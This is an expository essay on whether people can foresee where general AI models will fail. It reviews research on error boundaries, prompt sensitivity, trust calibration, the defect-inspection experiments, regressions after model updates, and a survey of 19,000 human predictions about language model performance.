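# Whether users can foresee where general AI models will fail

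## Why the place of an error can matter more than the error rate

A general-purpose AI model is a single system that people use for many unrelated jobs, from drafting a letter to explaining a blood test. The best-known kind is the large language model, which takes requests and answers them in ordinary language. A model's mistakes are usually reported as an error rate, the share of questions it gets wrong on a standard test. This rate doesn't show which kinds of request the model gets wrong. Someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer needs to know how reliable the model is on that request, and an average over a test set can be a poor guide to that.

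*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) gives an example from arithmetic. Early language models failed at sums like "20 + 183", but nobody used them as calculators, so the failures did little harm. Later models could add numbers of fifty digits or more, and people started to rely on them for arithmetic. Then a model would get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong and "3913 + 92 =" right. The later models were much better at addition, but their errors were more likely to take users by surprise.

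Those two requests have the same correct answer. A *meaning-preserving change* rewords, reformats or misspells a request without altering the correct answer, and a model's *prompt sensitivity* is how much its output changes when the wording does. The models in that study date from 2020 to 2023, and individual failures of this sort tend not to last. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on what current AI lacks, acknowledges that developers may already have fixed one of its own examples, but maintains that in general "it's hard to predict what models fail at and why".

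### The argument in five steps

The claim is that this unpredictability does more damage than the lost accuracy. It runs as follows.

1. To rely safely on an imperfect system, a person has to know roughly where it fails, that is, where its *error boundary* runs between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. This is mostly logic: a person who cannot tell the two apart can only accept everything, check everything or refuse everything. Whether people really do better when the boundary is easy to learn is an empirical matter, and the defect-inspection experiments address it.
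2. People learn where a system fails by generalizing from cases that look alike to them. Out of this they build a *mental model*, a working idea of when the system will be right and when wrong. This step is empirical, and the study of 19,000 human predictions tests it.
3. General models sometimes treat those look-alike cases differently. This too is empirical, and the easiest part to test, because it needs only the models. The evidence comes from 32 language models asked in 15 ways, from newer models under changes of wording, and from *agents*, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps using tools.
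4. So users' mental models stay inaccurate even when average accuracy is high. This follows only if people fail to learn the odd pattern with practice, so it needs evidence of its own. The 19,000 predictions supply some, and so do the people who checked the answers of the 32 models.
5. So *trust calibration* suffers (the match between how far a person trusts a system and how far it deserves it), and so do *anticipatory monitoring* (directing attention in advance to the moments when a system is likely to fail) and the division of labour between person and machine. All of this is empirical. The studies of patients, engine gauges and diagrams bear on it.

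People may not learn where a model fails, partly because they often get no feedback. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants followed a language model's advice at a high rate from the first trial (83% in one experiment). When nobody told them the correct answers, their *reliance* (whether they accept, check or ignore an output) did not significantly adjust to the model's real ability. Reliance on a consistently unhelpful model fell to about chance level, 21%, only among people who had feedback and were already very confident in their own answer. Consistent failure is about the simplest error pattern there is, so if people miss it without feedback, a patchy pattern should be even harder to notice.

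### Two systems with the same average

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%, that succeed under different combinations of winding roads and fog. How winding the road is would be nearly enough to predict the first car's performance, and fog would be nearly enough for the second. Predicting the next two requires both. The last two follow a more complicated pattern, if any. A passenger could therefore use a map to decide whether to ride in the first car, but would have only the 62.5% average to judge the last.

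Gans (2026) makes the same point with arithmetic in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. A model's knowledge is like a bridge. The pylons are tasks whose answers it knows, and the planks between them are its interpolations, which sag more on longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who can tolerate an average span of 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the 5-metre figure, but should refuse it because the average they would experience is 6.8 metres.

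In Gans's formula, the payoff from using the model on a task x is U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q, where σ²(x) is the expected squared error at x and q is larger when the stakes are low or checking is easy. Not using the model has a payoff of 0. Over a span of length X the expected error averages X/6, so a tolerance of 6 metres corresponds to q = 1. A walker who cannot see the pylons then gets 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13 per task, and does better to stay off the bridge. A walker who can see them uses only the short spans, gets 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67 on the fifth of tasks that fall there, and averages about +0.13 over all tasks. The bridge is the same in both cases, and the payoffs differ only because the second walker knows where it is weak.

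The argument weakens once an AI model is accurate enough for the task. If the number of pylons in the same example doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. They are still just as uneven in proportion, which is how Gans explains why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores climb. But the experienced average is now 3.4 metres, well inside the tolerance, so a walker with q = 1 gains nothing from seeing the pylons. Gans likewise says that once a model is good enough for blind use, further accuracy and knowledge of its weak spots become substitutes. If higher stakes reduce the tolerance to 3 metres, the average span is too wide again and seeing the pylons helps. How much the place of an error matters therefore depends on how much harm an error does. Gans's model is theoretical, and it scatters the pylons at random and adds new ones evenly, whereas a developer might fill the widest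 gaps first.

Gans also derives a limit on how fast users can learn from experience where a model is unreliable. Even a sophisticated user learns slowly when tasks vary along many dimensions or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks.

### Appropriate trust

Researchers studied how people rely on automation long before language models. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed work on pilots, plant operators and others who supervise machines. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but doesn't fully determine. They call relying on automation too much misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They call relying on it too little disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected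 automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

In their account, whether trust is appropriate depends on three properties. *Calibration* is how well a person's trust matches the system's capability overall. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and it is poor when large differences in capability change trust only a little. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Specificity is functional when a person trusts one mode or subfunction more than another, and temporal when trust changes with the circumstances that make the system better or worse.

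Suppose a model is right on 99% of one type of request and 81% of another, and the two types are equally common. Its average accuracy is 90%. A user who always trusts it as a 90% system has perfect calibration overall but no resolution, because their trust stays the same when the model's capability differs by 18 points. If the weak type is letters in Welsh, the user will probably learn the difference after some weeks of use with feedback. But if the weak requests begin with "Add" and the strong ones end in an equals sign, the user has no category that separates them. The user can still tally errors and arrive at 90%, so calibration is still possible. Resolution does not develop, and neither does functional specificity, because the user sees both types as one function, sums. Temporal specificity does not develop either, since nothing about the moment has visibly changed. Lee and See describe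 resolution and specificity as particularly critical when a machine's performance depends heavily on context.

Some of the older findings collected by Lee and See point the same way. A fault in one automatic controller lowered trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. People can evidently keep their trust specific when a machine has separate parts, but a chat window gives them a single interface for every task. Lee and See report that the loss of trust depended on both the size of a fault and whether operators could predict it. A small erratic fault lowered trust more than a large constant error. People also went on relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. These operators used controllers with a narrow job, so the results carry over to language models only by analogy. Lee and See also suggested that in some circumstances designers might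 do better to make automation simpler and less capable if people could then trust it appropriately, an idea that still seems relevant.

### Failing gradually and failing all at once

Engineers have a related preference for *graceful degradation*, in which a system's performance worsens gradually and visibly as conditions get harder. *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, Edwards and Lee's review of air traffic control research, contrasts this with a brittle system that suddenly breaks.

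Gradual decline is preferred because it gives people time to take over. An air traffic controller who has been supervising automation, without doing the work, needs time to understand the situation, find the problem and form a plan. Gradual decline also shows people what is causing the problem. If a driver-assistance system keeps its lane slightly less well as rain gets heavier, the driver learns that rain is the difficulty, expects worse in a storm, and takes the wheel early. That driver can stay inside a *safe operating region*, a range of tasks in which the system does not err or in which people catch its errors. Edwards and Lee's counterexample is an autopilot that keeps flying until the situation exceeds its rules and then disconnects, handing a probably uncontrollable aircraft to pilots who may not know what has happened.

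Failing on a trivial change of wording is worse than an autopilot disconnecting in rain. A crew can watch for heavier rain, but rewordings don't range from easy to hard, so users don't know which ones to watch for. The crew can also notice when the autopilot disconnects, whereas a wrong sum from a model looks just like a right one.

Overconfidence makes the problem worse. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries, and adds that people's estimate of where those boundaries lie "easily becomes misplaced and overconfident". Woods writes about organizations and infrastructure, where the boundary also moves over time. People who are wrong about where a boundary lies will look for failures in the wrong place, even if they check diligently.

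### Two things called calibration

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines a person's trust calibration by whether their judgements and behaviour track a system's actual capability "under the operating conditions users encounter". A questionnaire about general trust does not measure this. Confidence calibration is a property of the system, and refers to how closely its stated probability of being right matches how often it is right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the standard example in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, that answers marked 80% confident should be correct 80% of the time.

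A well-calibrated confidence score doesn't help a user who ignores it, and a user can learn where a system tends to fail even if it states no confidence at all. Good confidence calibration also isn't enough to show which answers to check. A model that is right 90% of the time and attaches "90%" to every answer has perfect confidence calibration, but its score is useless for picking out the wrong answers. The score lacks *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones case by case. The user who trusted every request at 90% has the same problem.

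### Human mistakes as the comparison

Institutions manage to depend on people even though people make mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, attribute this to patterns in human error. Mistakes cluster in topics a person knows little about, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. They also rise and fall with fatigue and distraction. And people tend to admit what they don't know, so those who are bad at calculus often answer calculus questions with "I don't know". Hospitals and accountants have built their checks around these patterns. The essay argues that model errors come at seemingly random times and don't cluster by topic, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Nor does the model's confidence drop when it makes a mistake.

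The essay gives no measurements for this, and "random" is too strong. Zhou and colleagues found that models err more on questions people find hard. The problem they report is that models still make errors on the easy ones.

Schneier and Sanders also concede that people answer differently when a question is reworded, and that the phrasing of an opinion poll can change its result drastically. Prompt sensitivity alone therefore does not distinguish models from people. But polls are a loose comparison, because respondents may be forming their opinions on the spot, whereas the sum of 3913 and 92 is fixed. Few adults who can work it out in symbols would get it wrong because the question used the word "Add". People have also had a lifetime's practice at guessing where other people go wrong. A fair comparison would give people and models the same factual questions in several wordings and ask a third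 party to predict the errors of each.

### Who holds the view, and how strongly

Zhou and colleagues write that in high-stakes areas "a predictable distribution of errors is paramount". Gans sees the root of the problem in the fact that "users care about local reliability" but see only global signals of quality. The abstract of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* says predictability "should be prioritised over performance", but the paper's discussion of self-driving cars makes only the weaker claim that the more predictable system is preferable, all else being equal. Hardly anyone would dispute the weaker claim. Rabanser and colleagues, who count predictability as one of four dimensions of agent reliability, take the stronger position. They would rather have a system whose failures people can expect than one that "fails rarely but unpredictably".

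A system that makes more errors can be the better choice if its user can foresee which requests it will get wrong. Suppose one system errs on 100 requests in 1,000, all of a kind the user recognizes, and another errs on 20, scattered unpredictably. The first system's user can do those 100 jobs by hand and have no errors left. The second system's user can accept every answer, including the 20 errors, which is better if an error is less than five times as bad as having to do a job by hand. Or the user can check all 1,000 answers and redo the 20 wrong ones, which is better if a check takes less than about a twelfth of the effort of doing the job. Checking works well for anagrams, since anyone can confirm a solution at a glance. Neither approach usually suits medical advice, because errors can do serious harm and a patient has little to check the advice against.

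The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025, and that companies have put many more of them to commercial use as a result. It also finds that even developers often cannot "anticipate specific failure modes" of their own models. Users have less information than developers, and as failures become rarer, they have fewer examples to learn from.

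## Learning when an assistant errs: the defect-inspection experiments

The first step of the argument assumes that people do better with an imperfect system when they can easily learn where it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which the player decides whether each object on a simulated assembly line is defective. An assistant called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button that gives the right answer. Accepting right advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The penalty is larger than the reward to imitate high-stakes decisions. The player gets feedback after every round.

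Players can't get better at spotting defects, because the software randomly sets what counts as a defect. They can only score well by learning when the assistant, Marvin, is wrong. This is a drastic simplification, but it isolates that skill. By contrast, when a doctor overrules a diagnostic program, an observer would struggle to tell whether she is using her knowledge of medicine or of the program.

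Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. To remove spam, they discarded the workers who scored in the bottom quarter, which left about 19 per version. But someone who tried hard and never worked out Marvin's errors would also score badly. The filter was the same for every version, so comparisons between versions are still informative, but the absolute scores probably overstate how well the average person would do.

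### What makes an error boundary easy to learn

*Beyond Accuracy* defines the error boundary as a function that takes an input and the model's output for it, and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it isn't. The user's mental model is a similar function, but it can only use the features the user has access to.

*Parsimony* is how simple the boundary is to describe. Bansal and colleagues write each boundary as a logical rule built from literals, such as "the patient is old". Literals joined by "and" form a conjunction, and conjunctions are joined by "or". For example, a hospital program might err when a patient is old and has high blood pressure, or is young and has low blood pressure. That boundary has two conjunctions of two literals each, so it is less parsimonious than one with only the first conjunction.

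*Stochasticity* is how far the errors depart from the rule. If the program is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and never about anyone else, its boundary is deterministic. If it is right about 10% of those patients, the boundary is somewhat stochastic.

*Task dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each input. It matters because each extra feature gives the user more possible boundaries to consider. If each feature has two values, three features allow 12 different rules of two literals, and ten features allow 180.

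### What the workers learned

On average, workers came closer to the best possible score as the rounds went by. Bansal and colleagues follow one worker in detail. Objects in her version had three visible features, and Marvin erred only on small circles. After accepting wrong advice about a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money several times on small blue circles before she learned to override Marvin on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she began to treat all small circles alike. This took her about 45 rounds, which seems like a lot for a two-feature rule with no exceptions and feedback every time.

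For a while her mental model was too narrow, which the paper calls over-fitted. It would have been over-generalized if she had overridden Marvin on every small shape. Overlooking an error costs 16 cents in the game, four times the 4 cents forgone by overriding good advice.

Workers scored lower when the boundary had two conjunctions instead of one. Bansal and colleagues randomly assigned workers equivalent rules, such as red squares for one and blue circles for another, in case some features were easier to notice. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose. But adding literals to a single conjunction raised scores, even though it made the rule longer. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. How easy a boundary is to work with evidently depends on more than the length of its description, and a narrow exception can be easier to work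 with than a broad one.

To test stochasticity, Bansal and colleagues varied the chance that Marvin would err when the rule applied and when it didn't. The payoffs determine what a worker can expect to earn by accepting Marvin's advice in each case.

| Chance of error outside the rule | Chance of error inside the rule | Average earnings from accepting outside | Average earnings from accepting inside | Share of workers choosing the best action |
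|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4 cents | −16 cents | rises over time to 100% |
| 0% | 85% | 4 cents | −13 cents | rises over time to 100% |
| 0% | 70% | 4 cents | −10 cents | rises over time to 100% |
| 15% | 85% | 1 cent | −13 cents | stays near 50% |

The last two columns show that workers could cope with a lot of noise as long as it stayed on one side of the boundary, though it made them warier. In the version with 70% errors inside the rule, fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin when its advice was right. Some of that caution may have been sensible, because accepting advice inside the rule loses 10 cents on average.

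Learning nearly stopped when errors could also happen outside the rule. The second and last versions in the table both had an 85% chance of error inside the rule, and differed only in the last version's 15% chance of error outside it. When every error falls inside the rule, each one is a reliable clue to what the rule is. If errors also happen outside it, a worker who has just lost 16 cents can't tell whether to widen her guess at the rule or attribute the loss to chance. If the rule covers a quarter of the objects, about 35% of Marvin's errors will fall outside it and mislead her.

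The payoffs may have contributed to this. A worker who knew the rule perfectly would earn 4 cents for each object outside it in the one-sided versions, but only 1 cent on average in the two-sided version. Someone who pressed "compute" every time would earn almost as much in the two-sided version, so workers had less reason to learn the rule. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this small reward from the difficulty of learning the rule.

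### What it is worth to know where the errors are

The game's payoffs also determine how much accuracy a worker should give up for errors she can locate. Suppose Marvin is right with probability p. A worker who accepts all of its advice earns 4p − 16(1 − p), or 20p − 16, cents a round on average. Below 80% accuracy she loses money and would do better to compute every time. A worker who can locate every error accepts only the correct advice and earns an average of 4p cents.

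A worker therefore earns 3.6 cents a round with a 90% accurate tool whose errors are known, but 3.0 cents with a 95% accurate tool whose errors nobody can locate, even though the second tool makes half as many errors. The second tool would need to be 98% accurate to match the first. Even a 75% accurate tool earns the worker 3.0 cents if the worker knows exactly where it fails.

In the game, overriding costs nothing and always gives the right answer, which favours the tool with known errors. But the worker overrides that tool in only one round in ten, so each override would have to cost her 6 cents, more than the reward for a right answer, before the 95% tool earned her as much.

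Subtracting the two formulas gives the value of knowing where the errors are, which is 16(1 − p), or 16 cents times the error rate. This is 1.6 cents a round at 90% accuracy and 0.16 cents at 99%. A 99% tool with errors nobody can locate earns 3.8 cents, more than a 90% tool whose errors users can locate. The smaller the penalty for wrong advice, the less accurate a tool with unlocatable errors has to be to match that 90% tool. It would need 95% accuracy if wrong advice cost 4 cents instead of 16, and 92% if it cost 1 cent, but about 99.8% if it cost 160 cents. As with Gans's bridge, predictability matters more than accuracy only when errors are fairly common or do a lot of harm.

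Real users usually have partial knowledge of where a tool fails. They might know that it is bad at a certain kind of job without knowing which answers are wrong. In the game, this helps only if more than 20% of the advice about that kind of job is wrong, because otherwise accepting the advice earns at least as much as overriding it. If all the errors of the 90% tool are in a category that makes up 30% of the objects, a third of the advice in that category is wrong. A worker who overrides the whole category earns 2.8 cents a round, compared with 2.0 for accepting everything. But if she can only narrow the errors down to a category that makes up 60% of the objects, a sixth of the advice there is wrong, so she should go on accepting it, and her knowledge, though correct, doesn't increase her earnings.

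This is a problem for anyone who uses the topic of a question to decide whether to trust a language model. If the model gets 95% of sums right and its errors depend on wording, overriding it on all sums will never be worthwhile at these stakes, even if the user knows that figure exactly.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choose the less stochastic of two models when their accuracy is similar. If the less stochastic model is slightly less accurate, they recommend weighing that loss against what users would lose through misplaced trust. They also warn that the desirable properties can conflict, since simplifying a boundary may make it more stochastic. In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) proves, for a simple setting, that the most accurate model need not produce the best team performance. Developers can improve the team's performance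 by taking the user's mental model into account during training.

### When two inputs look the same to the user

*Beyond Accuracy* gives several reasons why a real model's boundary may be stochastic. The outcome it predicts may be partly random, or its developer may have settled for a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong. The reason that matters most for rewording is *representation mismatch*, which means that the user and the model use different features of the same input. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take her medication when the electronic record doesn't show this, and the program may have recent measurements that the doctor hasn't seen.

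A mismatch between what Marvin and the worker can see can make a completely regular error boundary look random to her. For example, Marvin might err on every object with a hairline scratch and on no others, where the scratches are visible to its camera but too fine for the worker to see. If 85% of small circles and 15% of all other objects have a scratch, she faces the same odds as in the two-sided version of the game, where people barely improved. A better memory or closer attention to the visible features wouldn't help her much, because she can't see the scratches.

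Rewording a request can have the same effect. If a model fails on every sum that begins with "Add" and on no others, its errors are regular. But a user who writes a fifth of her sums that way, and thinks of them all as sums, sees the model fail on 20% of them for no apparent reason.

The comparison with the scratch isn't exact, because the worker can't see the scratch, whereas the user can see the word "Add" but has no reason to think it matters, so the errors look random to her. If that word were the only problem, telling her about it would solve it. But if hundreds of wordings caused trouble, she would have to learn a rule with hundreds of conjunctions, and the workers did worse with two than with one.

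### When an update moves the errors

Knowing where a model fails is useful only while it keeps failing in the same places. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the same game platform to study what happens when a new version replaces the one people have learned to work with. They call an update compatible if the new version still gets right what the old one got right. Compatible updates improved the team's performance, but incompatible ones made it worse even though the new version was more accurate.

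The payoffs from the defect-inspection game show how a more accurate tool can lower a worker's earnings. A worker who knows all the errors of a 90% accurate tool earns 3.6 cents a round. An update raises accuracy to 95%. It fixes all the old errors but introduces new ones on 5% of objects, all of which the tool used to get right. The worker doesn't know this, so she still overrides the tool on the 10% of objects it used to get wrong and accepts its advice on the other 90%. That advice is now right on 85% of objects and wrong on 5%, so she earns 4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.05 = 2.6 cents, over a quarter less than before. If she ignored what she had learned and accepted all the tool's advice, she would earn 3.0 cents.

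Until she notices that something has changed, any new error leaves her worse off, even though compatibility seems high in this example (about 94% of the answers that used to be right are still right). Each new error costs her 20 cents (the 4 she used to earn and the 16 she now loses), and she gains nothing from the fixes because she never accepts advice on those objects. If she eventually learns the new boundary, she will earn 3.8 cents, so the damage depends on how quickly people relearn and how often updates come.

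A more capable tool can also make a team less accurate for reasons unrelated to where the tool errs. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives this result theoretically from misplaced trust and from people's failure to account for overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. For example, if a doctor and a program have both looked at the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. So a fall in team performance after an update doesn't prove that the error boundary caused it. The game is more convincing about the boundary's effect than a study of real doctors would be, because its players have no evidence of their own about which objects are defective.

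*Updates in Human-AI Teams* found that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. It proposes adding a penalty during training for errors that the old version didn't make. Increasing compatibility generally reduces accuracy, though the first improvements tend to reduce it only slightly.

Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied updates to small language models with downloadable weights and looked for "negative flips", answers that went from right to wrong. In one case, asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale and its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Another question asked how much a teacher earns in a week from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each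 class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the total if only one weekday is counted.

On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, depending on the model, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu checked whether these flips from right to wrong were just the questions that the old version had found hard or answered with low confidence. This explained only some of the flips, and a smaller share as the tasks got harder. Sheng and Lu then tested several warning signs that a developer could compute from the two versions, but none worked best for every task and every update. Most users couldn't compute these signs, because doing so requires access to a model's internal workings.

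These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran without the explicit reasoning that stronger models do before answering, so the rates may not apply to the best current systems. But the study shows that an update can improve a model's average performance and still lose some of the answers it used to get right. Chatbot users may not know that an update has happened.

### From coloured shapes to ordinary language

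*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, starts from the same premise, that a team's performance depends both on the AI's accuracy and on whether people can detect its errors and understand its behaviour. It notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of error, so the evidence for the effect of parsimony and stochasticity rests heavily on one simple game.

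In most respects, a boundary is easier to learn in that game than with a language model. The workers got feedback after every round, which chatbot users often lack, and the objects had a short list of visible features. A request has too many features to list, including its topic, length, language, tone, spelling and the order in which it gives the facts. If people fail to learn a two-sided boundary under the game's conditions, they will probably fail with a chatbot too. Their success with small circles is much weaker evidence that chatbot users will succeed.

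In some ways, though, the game is harder than real use. Its rules are arbitrary, such as an assistant being bad at small circles, whereas real weaknesses often have causes that people can guess. Someone who knows that a model was trained on little Welsh text will expect its Welsh letters to be worse before reading any. The workers also could not judge Marvin's answer by looking at it, whereas a person who asks for a letter can read it and see that it is bad. The game is a better model of requests where a wrong answer looks just like a right one, such as a request for a sum or a dose. It also allows only acceptance or rejection, while people who work with a language model often keep part of an answer and correct the rest.

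Another difference is that Marvin does only one task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant that did three. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In every round they chose whether to let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

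Their estimates carried over from one task to the next. For every extra 10 points in someone's final estimate on one task, their first estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions with an estimate of 90% would therefore start trip planning about 18 to 24 points higher than someone who finished grammar with an estimate of 30%. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, so some carry-over is a reasonable first guess. In this experiment it was misleading because the researchers had fixed each task's accuracy separately.

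People were also slow to correct their first guess. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in a participant's estimate with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Under this rule, someone who starts at 50%, and holds that view about as firmly as if they had already seen four answers, should move to 60% after one right answer. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule requires, which in this example would take them to 55%.

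Errors were random within each task, so participants had no pattern to find and only needed to learn how often the assistant erred on that task. They learned this slowly, even with immediate feedback. A general-purpose model does far more than three tasks, and people may use it for many of them only once or twice. Their assumptions before any feedback will therefore matter more than they did in these experiments. The study of 19,000 human predictions measured how people form such assumptions about language models.

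## Guessing from one answer to the next: 19,000 human predictions

After seeing a model answer one question, a person has to guess how it will do on the next. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the pattern behind such guesses the *human generalization function*. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′. For example, a person who sees a model solve a college physics problem may conclude that it can do elementary maths, but nothing about how well it knows Japanese literature.

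### Performance on the questions people hand over

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions. If one model correctly answers every question that another does, plus some others, it can't score lower on any fixed set. Vafa and colleagues say that it *dominates* the other model. But users choose which questions to give a model based on what they believe about it, so the dominant model can score lower on the questions it receives.

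Their example compares two models on mathematics. Suppose there are 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The first model gets all the arithmetic right and nothing else. The second gets the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus right, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The first model's user works out that it can only do arithmetic and gives it only those 100 questions, so it scores 100%. The second model's user concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. That model gets 200 right, or 67%.

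That comparison slightly understates the usefulness of the second model, which gave its user twice as many right answers. Whether its user is worse off depends on how much an error loses compared with what a right answer gains. If the amounts are equal, the two users do equally well, since 200 − 100 = 100. In the defect-inspection game, where a right answer gains 4 cents and an error loses 16, the first user would earn $4 and the second would lose $8.

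Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one dominates the other, as long as the better one makes at least one error and the weaker one gets at least one question right. If the better model's users ask it only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model's users ask only a question it gets right, the better model scores 0% and the weaker one 100%. Real users wouldn't choose that badly, so the proof doesn't show how likely a reversal is, which depends on how people actually generalize.

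Biswas and colleagues found that people mostly act on their beliefs about an assistant's accuracy. The more accurate participants believed the three-task assistant to be, the more often they let it answer. But among participants who thought it equally accurate, those who were more confident in their own ability used it less.

### The survey

Each respondent read a question and estimated how likely a large language model was to answer it correctly (the *prior* belief). They then saw how an unnamed model had answered a different question, and made a new estimate for the first one (the *posterior* belief). Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions.

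The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models. Of these tasks, 57 came from MMLU and cover school and university subjects as well as practical fields such as law. The other 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, whose makers chose them because models had done poorly on them.

In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs didn't change anyone's belief. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. The seven stages produced 18,480 judgments. They then added 492 pairs for testing the predictions, each judged by at least eight people, and counted the majority response for each pair as one example, for a total of 18,972. Because of how the pairs were selected, the data can't be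 used to estimate how often one answer changes a user's mind in ordinary use, but they are more informative about which answers do.

Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. When Vafa and colleagues applied the trained BERT model to 10,000 random pairs, it gave an average probability of 46% that a person's belief would change after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the two questions also seemed to matter. People would probably not change their minds about whether a model could answer a complex chemistry question after it got a basic question about colour right, but they were more likely to if it got the colour question wrong. One respondent whose belief changed wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question". It is reasonable to expect a person who fails an easy question to fail a harder one, and the diagram experiment measures how the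 same expectation affects people's use of an AI system.

BERT predicted belief changes with an AUC of 0.81, which means it would score a random pair that changed beliefs above a random pair that didn't 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. The content of the questions evidently matters too, and people generalize in similar enough ways for a program to pick up the pattern. A developer could in principle use such a program to look for questions that users expect a model to get right but that it gets wrong.

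The 0.81 is probably too high for ordinary pairs. Vafa and colleagues drew two-thirds of the test pairs from the 1% with the highest chance of changing beliefs, as predicted by their model, and the rest from the 1% with the lowest. They did this to balance the test, but it left out the uncertain pairs in the middle, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

### The ranking at high stakes

Vafa and colleagues then asked how well these beliefs matched the performance of eight real models. They scored each pair of questions with a *weighted accuracy*:

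yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers the second question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's posterior belief. If the belief is 0.7 and the model is right, the score is 0.7 out of 1. If the model is wrong and α is 9, the score is 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 out of 9. Vafa and colleagues average these scores over many pairs and divide by the highest possible average, so the final score is between 0 and 1.

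The number α is the loss from an error divided by the value of a right answer. A person who hands over a question expects to gain b and lose α(1 − b), so handing it over is worthwhile only if b is at least α/(1 + α), the *deployment threshold*. In the defect-inspection game, α was 4, so the threshold was 80%. Three of the eight models scored as follows:

| Deployment threshold | α | Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | GPT-4 |
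|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst at 99%. Alpaca, a small model, went from last place to first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that smaller models do better when stakes are high. MIT's news article about the study, *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), also reports that simpler models outperformed GPT-4 when people put more weight on errors.

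I would not read the table that way, and neither should a hospital choosing a model.

At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to people's average doubt, 1 − b, about the questions the model gets wrong, and doesn't measure how well the model performs on the questions people hand over. The table therefore implies that, for the questions each model got wrong, people on average put the chance of a right answer at about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca.

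At that threshold, the number of errors hardly affects the score. Suppose, hypothetically, that GPT-4 gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and Alpaca gets 600 wrong. If users asked those questions in proportion to how strongly they believed the model would answer correctly, they would receive about 124 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 365 from Alpaca, yet Alpaca would still have the better score.
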